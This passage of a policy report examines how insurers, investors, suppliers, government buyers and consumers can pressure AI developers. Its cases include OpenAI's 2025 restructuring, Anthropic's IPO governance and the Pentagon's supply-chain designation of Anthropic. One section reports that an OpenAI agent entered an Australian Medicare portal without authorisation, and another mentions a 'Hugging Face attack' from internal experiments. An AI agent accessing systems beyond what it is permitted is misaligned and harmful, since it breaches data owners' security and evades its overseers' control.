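If a developer couldn't legally operate without insurance, an insurer's refusal would work like the loss of a licence, which is a sanction neither California nor New York has. But an insurer might refuse because it is short of capital rather than because the model is dangerous. Trout suggests that if developers won't form a mutual, the government could more or less force insurers to provide cover through a joint company. That company would have to insure every developer, so it couldn't refuse cover as a sanction and would have to rely on premiums and safety conditions.

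## Investors and lenders

A rich developer can do without most of its insurance, but even the largest developers need outside money to pay for computing power. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Investors and lenders could make safety a condition of their funding. If the developer refuses, their options depend on what they own and the contracts they have signed.

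### What each kind of pressure requires

| Action | What the investor or lender needs | Does it need a public listing? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new money | A developer that is short of cash | No |
| Set conditions in a loan | A developer that wants the loan | No |
| Appoint a director | A contractual right, or enough votes | No |
| Win a shareholder vote | Control of most of the votes | No |
| Sell shares | A willing buyer | Usually, for small investors |
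| Sue over misleading disclosure | Shares bought while the company was misleading buyers | Usually |

An early backer of a private company can often negotiate a board seat. Someone who buys ten shares on the stock exchange can't do that, but can sell the shares within seconds or join a lawsuit if the company hid something important.

### When the developer needs cash

OpenAI's need for money gave two state officials unusual power over it in 2025. In March, the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion funding round, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't turn its business into a more conventional company by the end of the year. A non-profit controlled OpenAI, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware could object to the change. They let it go ahead in October after OpenAI accepted several conditions, including that a safety committee of the non-profit could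 halt the release of a model.

SoftBank hadn't asked for that committee, but its deadline made delay expensive for OpenAI, and the attorneys general could cause delay. A regulator may therefore gain more from knowing when a developer must close a deal than from persuading the investor to care about safety.

That kind of opportunity has mostly passed at Anthropic, which went public in November 2026. Zinner reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, while about $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the 12 months after September. At that rate the new money alone would last about 20 months, so Anthropic could easily ignore a financier who threatened to withdraw this winter.

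Lenders can adjust their pressure more easily than investors can. Loan contracts usually contain covenants, promises that let the lender raise the interest rate or demand repayment if the borrower breaks them. Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion and agrees to pay an extra 0.1 percentage points in interest whenever an independent auditor finds that it has broken its own safety framework. A breach would cost it $10 million a year, compared with at most $3 million for a repeat violation of New York's RAISE Act. The rate could return to normal once the auditor was satisfied.

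But lenders mainly want their money back. The banks that avoided badly rated British nursing homes feared that the homes would fail. A frontier developer that files an incident report late can probably still repay its loans.

### Selling shares

When an investor sells shares, the buyer pays the seller, so the company loses no money. The sale can hurt the company only by lowering the share price. A lower price gives new investors a higher expected return, which is the company's cost of capital. If that cost rises far enough, some projects are no longer worth funding.

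Finance professors Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) estimated the size of this effect in *The Impact of Impact Investing*. In their model, it depends on how much money socially concerned investors control, how much of the market they avoid, and how closely the avoided companies' returns follow those of other companies. Concerned investors hold less than 2% of American stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies. The avoided companies' returns move closely with those of the rest, so other investors need little inducement to swap shares in one group for shares in the other.

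The estimated rise in the cost of capital is 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point. That is $440,000 a year on $10 billion of new capital. Concerned investors would have to hold more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect. Berk and van Binsbergen also found that a company's share price barely changed when it joined or left the index tracked by the largest social index fund.

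The estimate depends on who counts as a concerned investor. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, an interview about an earlier version of the work, gives a higher effect of 8 basis points, or $8 million a year on the same $10 billion, based on a trade group's generous count of such investors.

*The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (Advisor Perspectives, 2022) cites a 2019 study that found a bigger difference. In that study, a one-standard-deviation drop in a company's environmental, social and governance rating was associated with an expected return 13 basis points higher per month, or about 1.6 percentage points per year. Some of that gap may be because badly rated companies are riskier, not because investors sold their shares. Other investors would also have far less stock to absorb in a boycott of one AI developer than in a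 boycott of a quarter of the market, so the effect would probably be closer to the low estimates.

Refusing to buy new shares has a similar weakness. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that if a project is profitable, someone else will fund it. They think concerned investors would do better to buy shares and vote them.

### Voting the shares instead

Three economists, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, explain why voting could be so much stronger. In their model a company can stay "dirty" and cause harm worth *h*, or pay a cost *d* to become clean. Each shareholder gives some weight λ, between 0 and 1, to the welfare of other people. A shareholder who owns a fraction *f* of the company votes for the clean option if

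$$\lambda(h-d) > fd.$$

The left side is the net benefit to society, weighted by how much the shareholder cares, and the right side is the shareholder's own loss. Suppose a safety test costs a developer $100 million and prevents an expected $150 million of harm. Someone who owns a millionth of the company loses $100 and votes for the test if λ is above 0.000002. A founder who owns 10% loses $10 million and votes for it only if λ is above 0.2, which means the founder must value a dollar of benefit to strangers at more than 20 cents.

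In the model, the company does what is best for society if most voters care even slightly. Selling requires much more commitment, because nobody sells unless the most committed investors would pay most of the clean-up cost themselves. When investors do sell, selfish buyers undo part of the effect. Selling works better than voting only if most investors are purely selfish, and even then it generally falls short of the best outcome.

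The result for voting depends on a binding vote, diversified shareholders and general agreement about the size of the harm. Attanayake (2026) points out in *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* that American shareholder proposals aren't legally binding, although companies can feel pressure to take them seriously. Experts disagree widely about how much harm a frontier model might do. The person with the most votes at a technology company is often a founder whose fortune depends on that one company.

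### OpenAI in November 2023

Investors can also use their influence to defeat a company's internal checks. On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Five days later he returned to the job, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but had no vote on the board. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and said their colleagues could follow. Nadella later testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had wanted to keep "the band" together rather than see it start a competitor (Field and Lopatto, 2026). More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the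 board resigned. Many also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

On one reading, people with money at stake overruled directors who were doing their job. Helen Toner, one of those directors, testified that the board acted on a pattern of behaviour by Altman that included problems with honesty (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* recounts that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year. Mira Murati, who briefly replaced Altman, testified that he was sometimes deceptive with her and others (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Musk went further and alleged that Microsoft had helped engineer a "coup".

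On the other reading, investors and staff stopped an inept board from wrecking the company. Lopatto (2026) reported that Nadella received no details of why Altman had been dismissed and thought the board "sort of amateur city". Altman denied trying to deceive anyone and said he had returned at the board's invitation. Microsoft also had limited control over what followed. It suggested 14 new directors, but only one joined, and not until later. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that an outside law firm had found that the board had the discretion to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct did not require it. OpenAI also said that concerns about product safety had not prompted the dismissal.

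Both readings are partly true. The later testimony makes the directors' concerns hard to dismiss, but the directors lost the support of nearly all the staff by failing to explain themselves. The board's defeat matters even if it wasn't acting on a safety dispute, because directors can't oversee safety if the chief executive misleads them.

Microsoft had no vote, but it got the outcome it wanted because it could hire OpenAI's staff and give them chips. A regulator can expect such an investor to support safety measures that protect the value of its investment and resist those that threaten it.

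### Suppliers that own part of the developer

Since then, investors and suppliers have become harder to tell apart. When Anthropic went public, it also sold $26.0 billion of shares privately to seven chip and technology companies, according to Anthropic (2026). Several of the amounts below come from Zinner, who worked from the final prospectus. The OpenAI and xAI entries are older, and later deals may have changed them.

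| Developer | Supplier | Shareholding or investment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon | 14.6% of the company |
| Anthropic | Google | 13.4%, including about $10 billion bought in the private sale |
| Anthropic | AMD | $2.5 billion bought in the private sale |
| Anthropic | Broadcom | About $1 billion bought in the private sale |
| Anthropic | Nvidia, Microsoft, Micron and TSMC | About $12.5 billion between them in the private sale |
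| OpenAI | Microsoft | About 27% in October 2025 |
| OpenAI | Amazon and Nvidia | Up to $50 billion and $30 billion, announced in February 2026 |
| xAI | Nvidia | Part of a $20 billion round in January 2026 |

An AI firm can also own part of a supplier. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each as OpenAI deployed AMD's chips.

A supplier that enforces a rule against a developer it partly owns loses sales and also bears part of the developer's loss. In the earlier example of a 45-day service suspension, the developer lost about $49 million and the supplier lost $7.4 million in profit. If the supplier also owned 14.6% of the developer, as Amazon does of Anthropic, it would lose another $7.2 million, so a state would have to threaten it with roughly twice as much to get it to act.

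Anthropic put its own value at $965 billion after a funding round in May 2026. If news of a suspension reduced that by 5%, a stake the size of Amazon's would lose about $7 billion.

A shareholder has a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company. But it bears only its share of the company's losses and none of the harm to outsiders, so it will accept more risk than the public would want.

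Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, so they have a great deal to lose from punishing it. They also can't vote to change its policy because, like the seven companies in the private sale, they hold Class N shares, which pay the same as ordinary shares but carry no general vote.

Zinner says that suppliers' agreements with Anthropic govern when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Broadcom, for instance, supplies Anthropic with equipment and offers to finance some of the payments for it. An agreement like that could include a safety condition, but Zinner cautions that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to press Anthropic.

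### AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta

Shareholders in the big listed technology companies have been voting on AI for several years, and mostly voting no. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by a firm that advises investors on how to vote, found that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Glass Lewis and Westcott (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review*, give these results:

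| Request | Company | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on how AI and data centres affect climate targets | Amazon | 20.1% | 18.4% |
| Assess the risks of using outside data unethically in AI | Alphabet | 12.4% | 12.3% |
| Assess the risks of using outside data unethically in AI | Meta | 9.9% | 10.2% |
| Act on AI-generated misinformation | Alphabet | | 9.3% |
| Make the audit committee responsible for AI | Alphabet | | 3.7% |

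The overall results understate support among other shareholders, because founders control 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. If the founders voted against the data proposals, at least 26% of the other votes at each company were in favour. That is respectable for a proposal the board opposes, but still a clear defeat. On the same assumption, only about 8% of other votes supported giving Alphabet's audit committee responsibility for AI, so the founders' votes don't explain every failure.

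None of these proposals called for anything like the incident reports or safety frameworks that California and New York require. Investors might be more willing to support a proposal that a company obey an existing law, especially after a regulator has found a breach.

### The rule that puts proposals on the ballot

Shareholders can make such requests cheaply because Rule 14a-8, a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulation, requires listed companies to include qualifying proposals in the voting papers they send to all shareholders. An investor must have held at least $25,000 of stock for at least a year, or a smaller amount for longer.

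The SEC's staff used to tell companies whether they could safely leave out a shareholder proposal, but largely stopped in November 2025. Companies overall omitted 22% of proposals in 2026, about the same as the year before, according to Westcott. But the change seems to have mattered at Amazon. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals, and four of them still reached a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, including one on responsible AI, and none reached a vote. A coalition of union-linked investors urged votes against the directors responsible, but shareholders overwhelmingly supported them.

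Going to court worked better in some cases. The New York State Common Retirement Fund, which invests public employees' pensions, won an order making the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club include its shareholder proposal on deforestation. The fund later withdrew the proposal, probably because the company had agreed to do something. A state with weak sanctions on AI developers may therefore have a useful ally in its own pension fund, though the fund's managers have to act for the pensioners, not the attorney general.

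In September 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing the rule and leaving shareholder proposals to state law and companies' governing documents. It argues in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) that the rule exceeds its legal authority. McRitchie (2026), in *Lobby Day*, says that comments closed on 20 November and a final vote could come before the 2027 season of annual meetings. McRitchie, who files many proposals himself, objects that the SEC counted savings to companies of about $39.6 million a year but put no dollar value on any benefit. Webb and Gambetta (2026), in *SEC shareholder proposal changes*, say that opponents may sue to block the change and that some investors fear states will compete to offer companies the weakest shareholder rights.

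### What going public changes

Anthropic's listing gave public shareholders very little power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds one special share with 50.1% of the general vote. All the ordinary shares together have 49.9%, so the founders would win even if every outside shareholder voted against them.

That general vote elects only three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they choose new trustees themselves. This makes it harder for investors to do what they did at OpenAI, at least by voting. A regulator who won over every public shareholder still couldn't replace a director. But staff could still threaten to leave, and suppliers could withhold chips or money.

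Disclosure is the more useful result of the listing. Anthropic now has to report regularly on its business and its important risks, and its prospectus has already revealed the gaps in its insurance. If a prospectus contains an important false statement, people who bought the shares can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic and its existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83. If a hidden incident came to light and the price fell to $78, buyers could claim up to

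$$1.127 \text{ billion} \times (\$83-\$78) \approx \$5.6 \text{ billion},$$

less any part of the fall that Anthropic could show had other causes. They have no such claim while the shares trade above the offer price. For later statements, investors generally have to prove intent or recklessness.

These suits can turn a regulator's finding into a much larger penalty. An attorney general who proved that a company had lied in its incident reports might collect $1 million, but shareholders' lawyers could use the same evidence to sue for more. Rhode Island's public pension fund led such a case against Alphabet, which had found a privacy flaw in its social network Google+ in 2018 and not told investors. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. The settlement was more than 100 times New York's maximum fine for a repeat violation, but the case took over five years and the amount equaled about ten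 hours of Alphabet's revenue.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed company can sue to enforce that duty if together they own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A pension fund could easily meet that threshold. Winning would be difficult because courts give directors wide discretion over that balance.

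Shareholders have even less leverage over xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Musk held more than three-quarters of the votes according to SpaceX's filings with the communications regulator years earlier, and he probably kept firm control after the share sale. Investors can't sell their stake in xAI without also selling their stake in the rocket and satellite businesses. SpaceX also has to disclose an incident at xAI only if it is important to the whole company, so it might never report a failure that Anthropic would have to disclose to investors.

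SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Westcott explains that Texas now lets companies limit proposals to shareholders who own $1 million of stock or 3% of the company, have held it for six months, and solicit the holders of at least 67% of the shares. Companies can also require shareholders to own up to 3% of the stock before suing directors on the company's behalf. If the SEC abolishes its rule and SpaceX adopts these limits, a large pension fund could still afford to put a question about Grok to a vote, but most other shareholders couldn't.

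## Business and government customers

Customers can stop buying without anyone's permission, whereas public shareholders of Anthropic or SpaceX can't outvote the people in charge. Large customers can also negotiate safety rules into a contract before they sign. In 2026 the US military went much further than negotiating and pressed Anthropic through its other customers to remove the company's limits on military use of its models. This is the best-documented case of this kind of pressure, and its aim was unrelated to making AI safer.

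### How a buyer sets rules

A hospital group that wants an AI model to draft letters to patients might first send the developer a questionnaire about security, data handling and testing. It may also ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant examines a supplier's controls over data, or a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Both cover the company's procedures but don't show whether the model gives safe advice.

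The contract can then include several kinds of rule:

- An audit clause lets the buyer, or an examiner it appoints, inspect the supplier's records.
- An incident-notice clause makes the supplier report failures within a fixed time, often one to three days.
- A change clause requires a warning before the supplier replaces the model with a new version.
- A suspension right lets the buyer stop using the product, and stop paying, until the supplier has fixed a problem.
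- A flow-down clause makes the supplier put the same terms in its contracts with subcontractors.

Flow-down clauses can bind companies that have never dealt with the original buyer. American defence contractors must report cyberattacks that affect certain military information within 72 hours, and must include the same duty in subcontracts involving that information. A small software firm three levels down the supply chain may therefore have to report to the Pentagon.

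Some buyers have to insist on such terms. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to include inspection and audit rights in contracts for technology that supports their critical functions, and to have a plan for leaving the supplier. A bank that buys an AI model for such a function can't drop these terms even if the developer objects.

### The EU's model clauses and what a buyer can check

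In March 2025 the European Commission published updated model contract clauses that public bodies can choose to use when they buy AI. One version is for systems that the AI Act treats as high-risk, such as software that helps decide who gets welfare benefits, and a lighter version is for other systems.

Under the high-risk version, the supplier must manage risks throughout the contract, document the system and its training data, keep automatic logs and make human oversight possible. It must also meet agreed levels of accuracy and cybersecurity, correct faults, cooperate with audits, and help the public body explain the system's role in a decision about a particular person. The buyer has to add its own terms on price, liability and intellectual property.

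The clauses cover the system that the public body receives, so a supplier could probably satisfy all of them while running reckless experiments on an unreleased model.

A buyer can test the model on its own work, read the logs of its own use, and confirm that a certificate is genuine. It usually can't tell whether the developer ran the internal safety tests it describes, or how many incidents other customers have had.

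Even a buyer's own tests can miss a rare fault. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 prompts, 10,000 independent tests have a 63% chance of triggering the fault and 30,000 have a 95% chance. Someone also has to recognise the dangerous answer and repeat the tests when the developer replaces the model, which a defence ministry might do but a town council won't.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, worked with cloud companies to test each new version of Anthropic's model, Claude, before approving it. The tests used prompts that imitated real tasks. Once the military had installed a model, Anthropic couldn't see the prompts, change the model or switch it off.

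### What the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its ordinary terms but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company had no technical way to enforce either limit.

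In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

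The Pentagon held that the military should decide how to use its tools within the law and that no company should have a veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports that identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the Pentagon acted, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude.

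Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or refuse its business. But he thinks a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty for commanders if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

Each side could reasonably have walked away at that point. Instead, on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department or the department's affiliates. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods needed for national defence. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

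### The order to contractors

The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth posted that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal measures that followed were much narrower:

| Measure | Who had to act | What they had to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Every federal agency | Any use of Anthropic's technology |
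| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Every company that does business with the military | Any business with Anthropic, including civilian work |
| Formal designation, 3 March | The department and its contractors | Buying from Anthropic for national security systems |
| Chief information officer's memo, 5 March | The department's offices and contractors | Using Anthropic's products in the department's systems, within 180 days |

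Taken literally, Hegseth's post covered Anthropic's suppliers as well as its customers. Amazon, one of those suppliers, also sells cloud services to the military, so it would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, in which it owns a large stake. The Pentagon could therefore have threatened Anthropic's access to computing power without a rule specifically restricting it.

The law firm Venable, in *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, compared Hegseth's post to the "Huawei ban", which forbids federal contractors to use certain telecommunications equipment even in work unrelated to their federal contracts. Congress had explicitly authorised that ban but had passed no comparable law for Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute supported his order, and asked the court to assume he hadn't meant it literally.

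But an order can frighten contractors even if it is unlawful. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce the order by quietly giving contracts to other companies. A contractor that lost the work might never be able to prove why.

Some contractors reacted before the scope of the designation was clear. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, reported that the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin would follow the administration's direction and look for other models. Lockheed expected little disruption because it didn't depend on any single supplier. Microsoft's lawyers studied the designation and decided the company could continue working with Anthropic outside defence.

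The fear spread to companies with no military work. In evidence to the court, Anthropic said more than 100 business customers had contacted it with doubts about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a rival's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* quotes an industry source who said contractors feared punishment for past decisions or public positions, however well they did their jobs.

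Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year on average. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions", or at least 20 times the agreement's annual value. It made that estimate for a lawsuit, which gave it a reason to choose a high figure, but most of the pressure still clearly came from what other customers might do. The Pentagon was using networked escalation, though unlike most regulators it also had enormous power of its own.

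### Two laws, two courts and two results

Hegseth had based the designation on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her, including both social media orders. She didn't require the military to buy Claude. The government appealed without asking for an emergency stay.

The second designation stayed in force because the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, refused on 8 April to suspend it while the case continued. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges gave more weight to the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war than to one company's financial loss.

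Lin made her decision permanent on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements. In a four-page memo, the Pentagon had cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. She also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before acting.

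Section 3252, the statute in Lin's case, is about an "adversary" that might sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin took this to mean covert acts, not an open argument over contract terms. The Pentagon hadn't shown that it had considered any milder measure, as the statute requires. By then it had also stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with Claude in the middle of an operation.

Lin also thought the Pentagon's conduct was inconsistent with its claim that Anthropic was a risk. Days before calling the company a risk, Hegseth had threatened to declare it essential. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work.

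The judge called Hegseth's order to contractors a "secondary boycott", meaning pressure on people who do business with the target, and held that he had no authority to impose it. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his powers. MeriTalk reported that the ruling also covered eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, that had issued final orders to drop Claude.

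A week later Michael announced that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk for the department and the defence industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The second designation was still legally in force, although the announcement sounded like defiance of the judge. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one.

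| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct beyond sabotage | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes, in Lin's reading | No, in the majority's reading |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic couldn't alter an installed model, but the military would need new versions, and Anthropic shaped Claude's behaviour when it trained each one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

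Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at deceptive and subversive acts. She also noted that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, shares that worry. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns contractors that the government could now treat openly stated licence terms as a security threat.

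The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower statute. But the two courts disagree about motive, since the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. They probably differ partly because they were judging different actions. A military that wants unrestricted use has an obvious reason to stop buying a restricted product, but that doesn't explain a ban on selling office furniture to Anthropic.

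On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that American companies otherwise risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

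### What the pressure achieved

The Pentagon found other suppliers but did not get Anthropic to accept the term. By June, according to Michael, it had completed about two-thirds of its move to competitors, including OpenAI and Google. MeriTalk reports a 29 September deadline for the department and its contractors to finish removing Anthropic's software.

It is less clear how far the Pentagon got rid of the limits themselves. OpenAI announced its own deal for classified systems within hours of the February orders. It said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it later amended the agreement. Amodei called the deal "safety theater" in a note to staff, but soon apologised for the note. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI or Amodei is right without seeing the full contract and evidence of how the military uses the models.

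The Pentagon also gave Anthropic little reason to yield once the dispute was public. In responsive regulation, a firm that yields can expect the pressure to ease, but Trump announced that the government would never do business with Anthropic again, and Hegseth called his own decision final. Lin inferred from a later government filing that simply accepting the Pentagon's terms on the day of the deadline wouldn't have saved the company. Michael's friendly email suggests that a way back existed in private, but the official in charge of the negotiations and the officials making the threats don't seem to have been following the same plan.

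A government that wanted safer AI could use many of the same methods. It could refuse to buy from a developer that had concealed an incident, and require its contractors to exclude that developer from government work. Like Lockheed, contractors would comply because the government matters much more to them as a customer than any AI company does as a supplier. The rule's purpose makes little difference to them, and a later administration could reverse the rule.

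### Australia after the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November that the government didn't find out until September ("Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach"). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

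The government had an obvious grievance about safety and a large budget for software, but its main response, as the article's title suggests, was to plan new rules. It is unclear whether any agencies or private customers also cut their spending on OpenAI's products.

As a buyer, the government could have asked for a 72-hour notice clause. This would have cut a delay of about three months to three days, but only if the clause was drafted broadly enough. An ordinary clause covers failures in the service the customer uses, so an agency that buys ChatGPT for its office staff may have no contractual right to be told about a different OpenAI agent that enters a different government system without permission.

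A better clause would require the developer to report any unauthorised access by its models to any Australian government system, whichever contract or experiment the model was working on. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency already publishes model clauses for AI purchases and could add this one to them. If the developer broke the clause, agencies could stop adding users, then suspend the less important services, and lift both restrictions after an independent check.

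However, suspension would also have hurt the agencies, since staff who rely on an AI model would have lost it for weeks over a breach whose direct effects the prime minister himself considered minor. Cancelling a contract disrupts the department that cancels it, unlike a new law, whose burden is spread across the whole industry.

### Consumer boycotts

Ordinary users can leave more easily, and some did after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. TechCrunch, citing the analytics firm Sensor Tower, reported that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app were 295% higher on 28 February than the day before, just after OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal. Anthropic said that more than a million people were signing up for Claude every day. O'Brien and Toropin wrote that Claude became the top AI app in Apple's app store in more than 20 countries.

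These figures are good evidence of a sudden reaction but poor evidence of lasting pressure. A 295% increase means about four times the usual number of uninstalls, and on a normal day very few of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users delete the app. People who delete it can still use the website, and those who sign up for Claude may keep paying for both. Publicity from the dispute would also have attracted people who had no opinion about it.

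OpenAI amended its agreement within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Users' uninstalls may have contributed to the change, but journalists and some of OpenAI's own staff were criticising the company at the same time, so nobody can isolate the effect of the uninstalls.

Research on food brands suggests such effects may fade. In *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (2023), Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu studied Goya, an American food company whose chief executive praised Trump in 2020. Trump's opponents called for a boycott, while his supporters urged people to buy Goya products. Goya's sales rose by 22%, but the increase disappeared within three weeks. Some boycotts do last. Bud Light lost roughly a quarter of its American sales in 2023 after a conservative campaign, but its customers could find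 other beers on the same shelf at similar prices.

### Why large buyers seldom leave

A business that builds software around one model has more to redo if it switches than a person who uses an app. Its engineers have written instructions that suit that model, its lawyers have approved the contract, and its staff have learned where the model makes mistakes. Few other companies sell models of the same quality.

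Suppose an insurance company saves $20 million a year by using a developer's model to process claims, and the best rival would save it $18 million. Moving would cost $3 million. Write *g* for the yearly advantage of the current model, *S* for the cost of moving, and *r* for the yearly loss the company expects from the developer's carelessness and could avoid by leaving. Over *T* years, it gains by leaving if

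$$rT > gT + S.$$

With a 1% yearly chance of losing $50 million, *r* is $0.5 million. Over two years, leaving avoids an expected loss of $1 million but costs $7 million, so the company stays.

The formula leaves out harm to outsiders. If the developer's experiments also create an expected loss of $100 million for hospitals and banks that never bought the model, the insurance company's calculation doesn't change. A customer will therefore press hardest about faults in the product it uses and least about internal experiments like the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

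Switching developers may not reduce the buyer's risk. If OpenAI is right that every major lab has identified the problem California is suing it over, the buyer pays to switch and gets a similar developer.

The usual reply is that switching has become easy. Many companies now connect to models through software that can send the same request to several developers, so part of changing supplier can be as simple as changing a setting. Suppose this cuts the cost of switching in the example to $300,000, and a better rival cuts the current model's advantage to $200,000 a year. Leaving now would then cost $700,000 over two years and avoid an expected loss of $1 million, so the company should switch.

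The Pentagon's experience supports this reply. The department had relied on a single AI supplier, and Claude was inside classified systems, where Michael said integration is much harder than on a public cloud. The department still completed most of the move in about three months. Lockheed, which already used several models, could comply almost immediately. Michael has since promised that the Pentagon will "never again" depend on one model, which will make its next threat to leave more believable.

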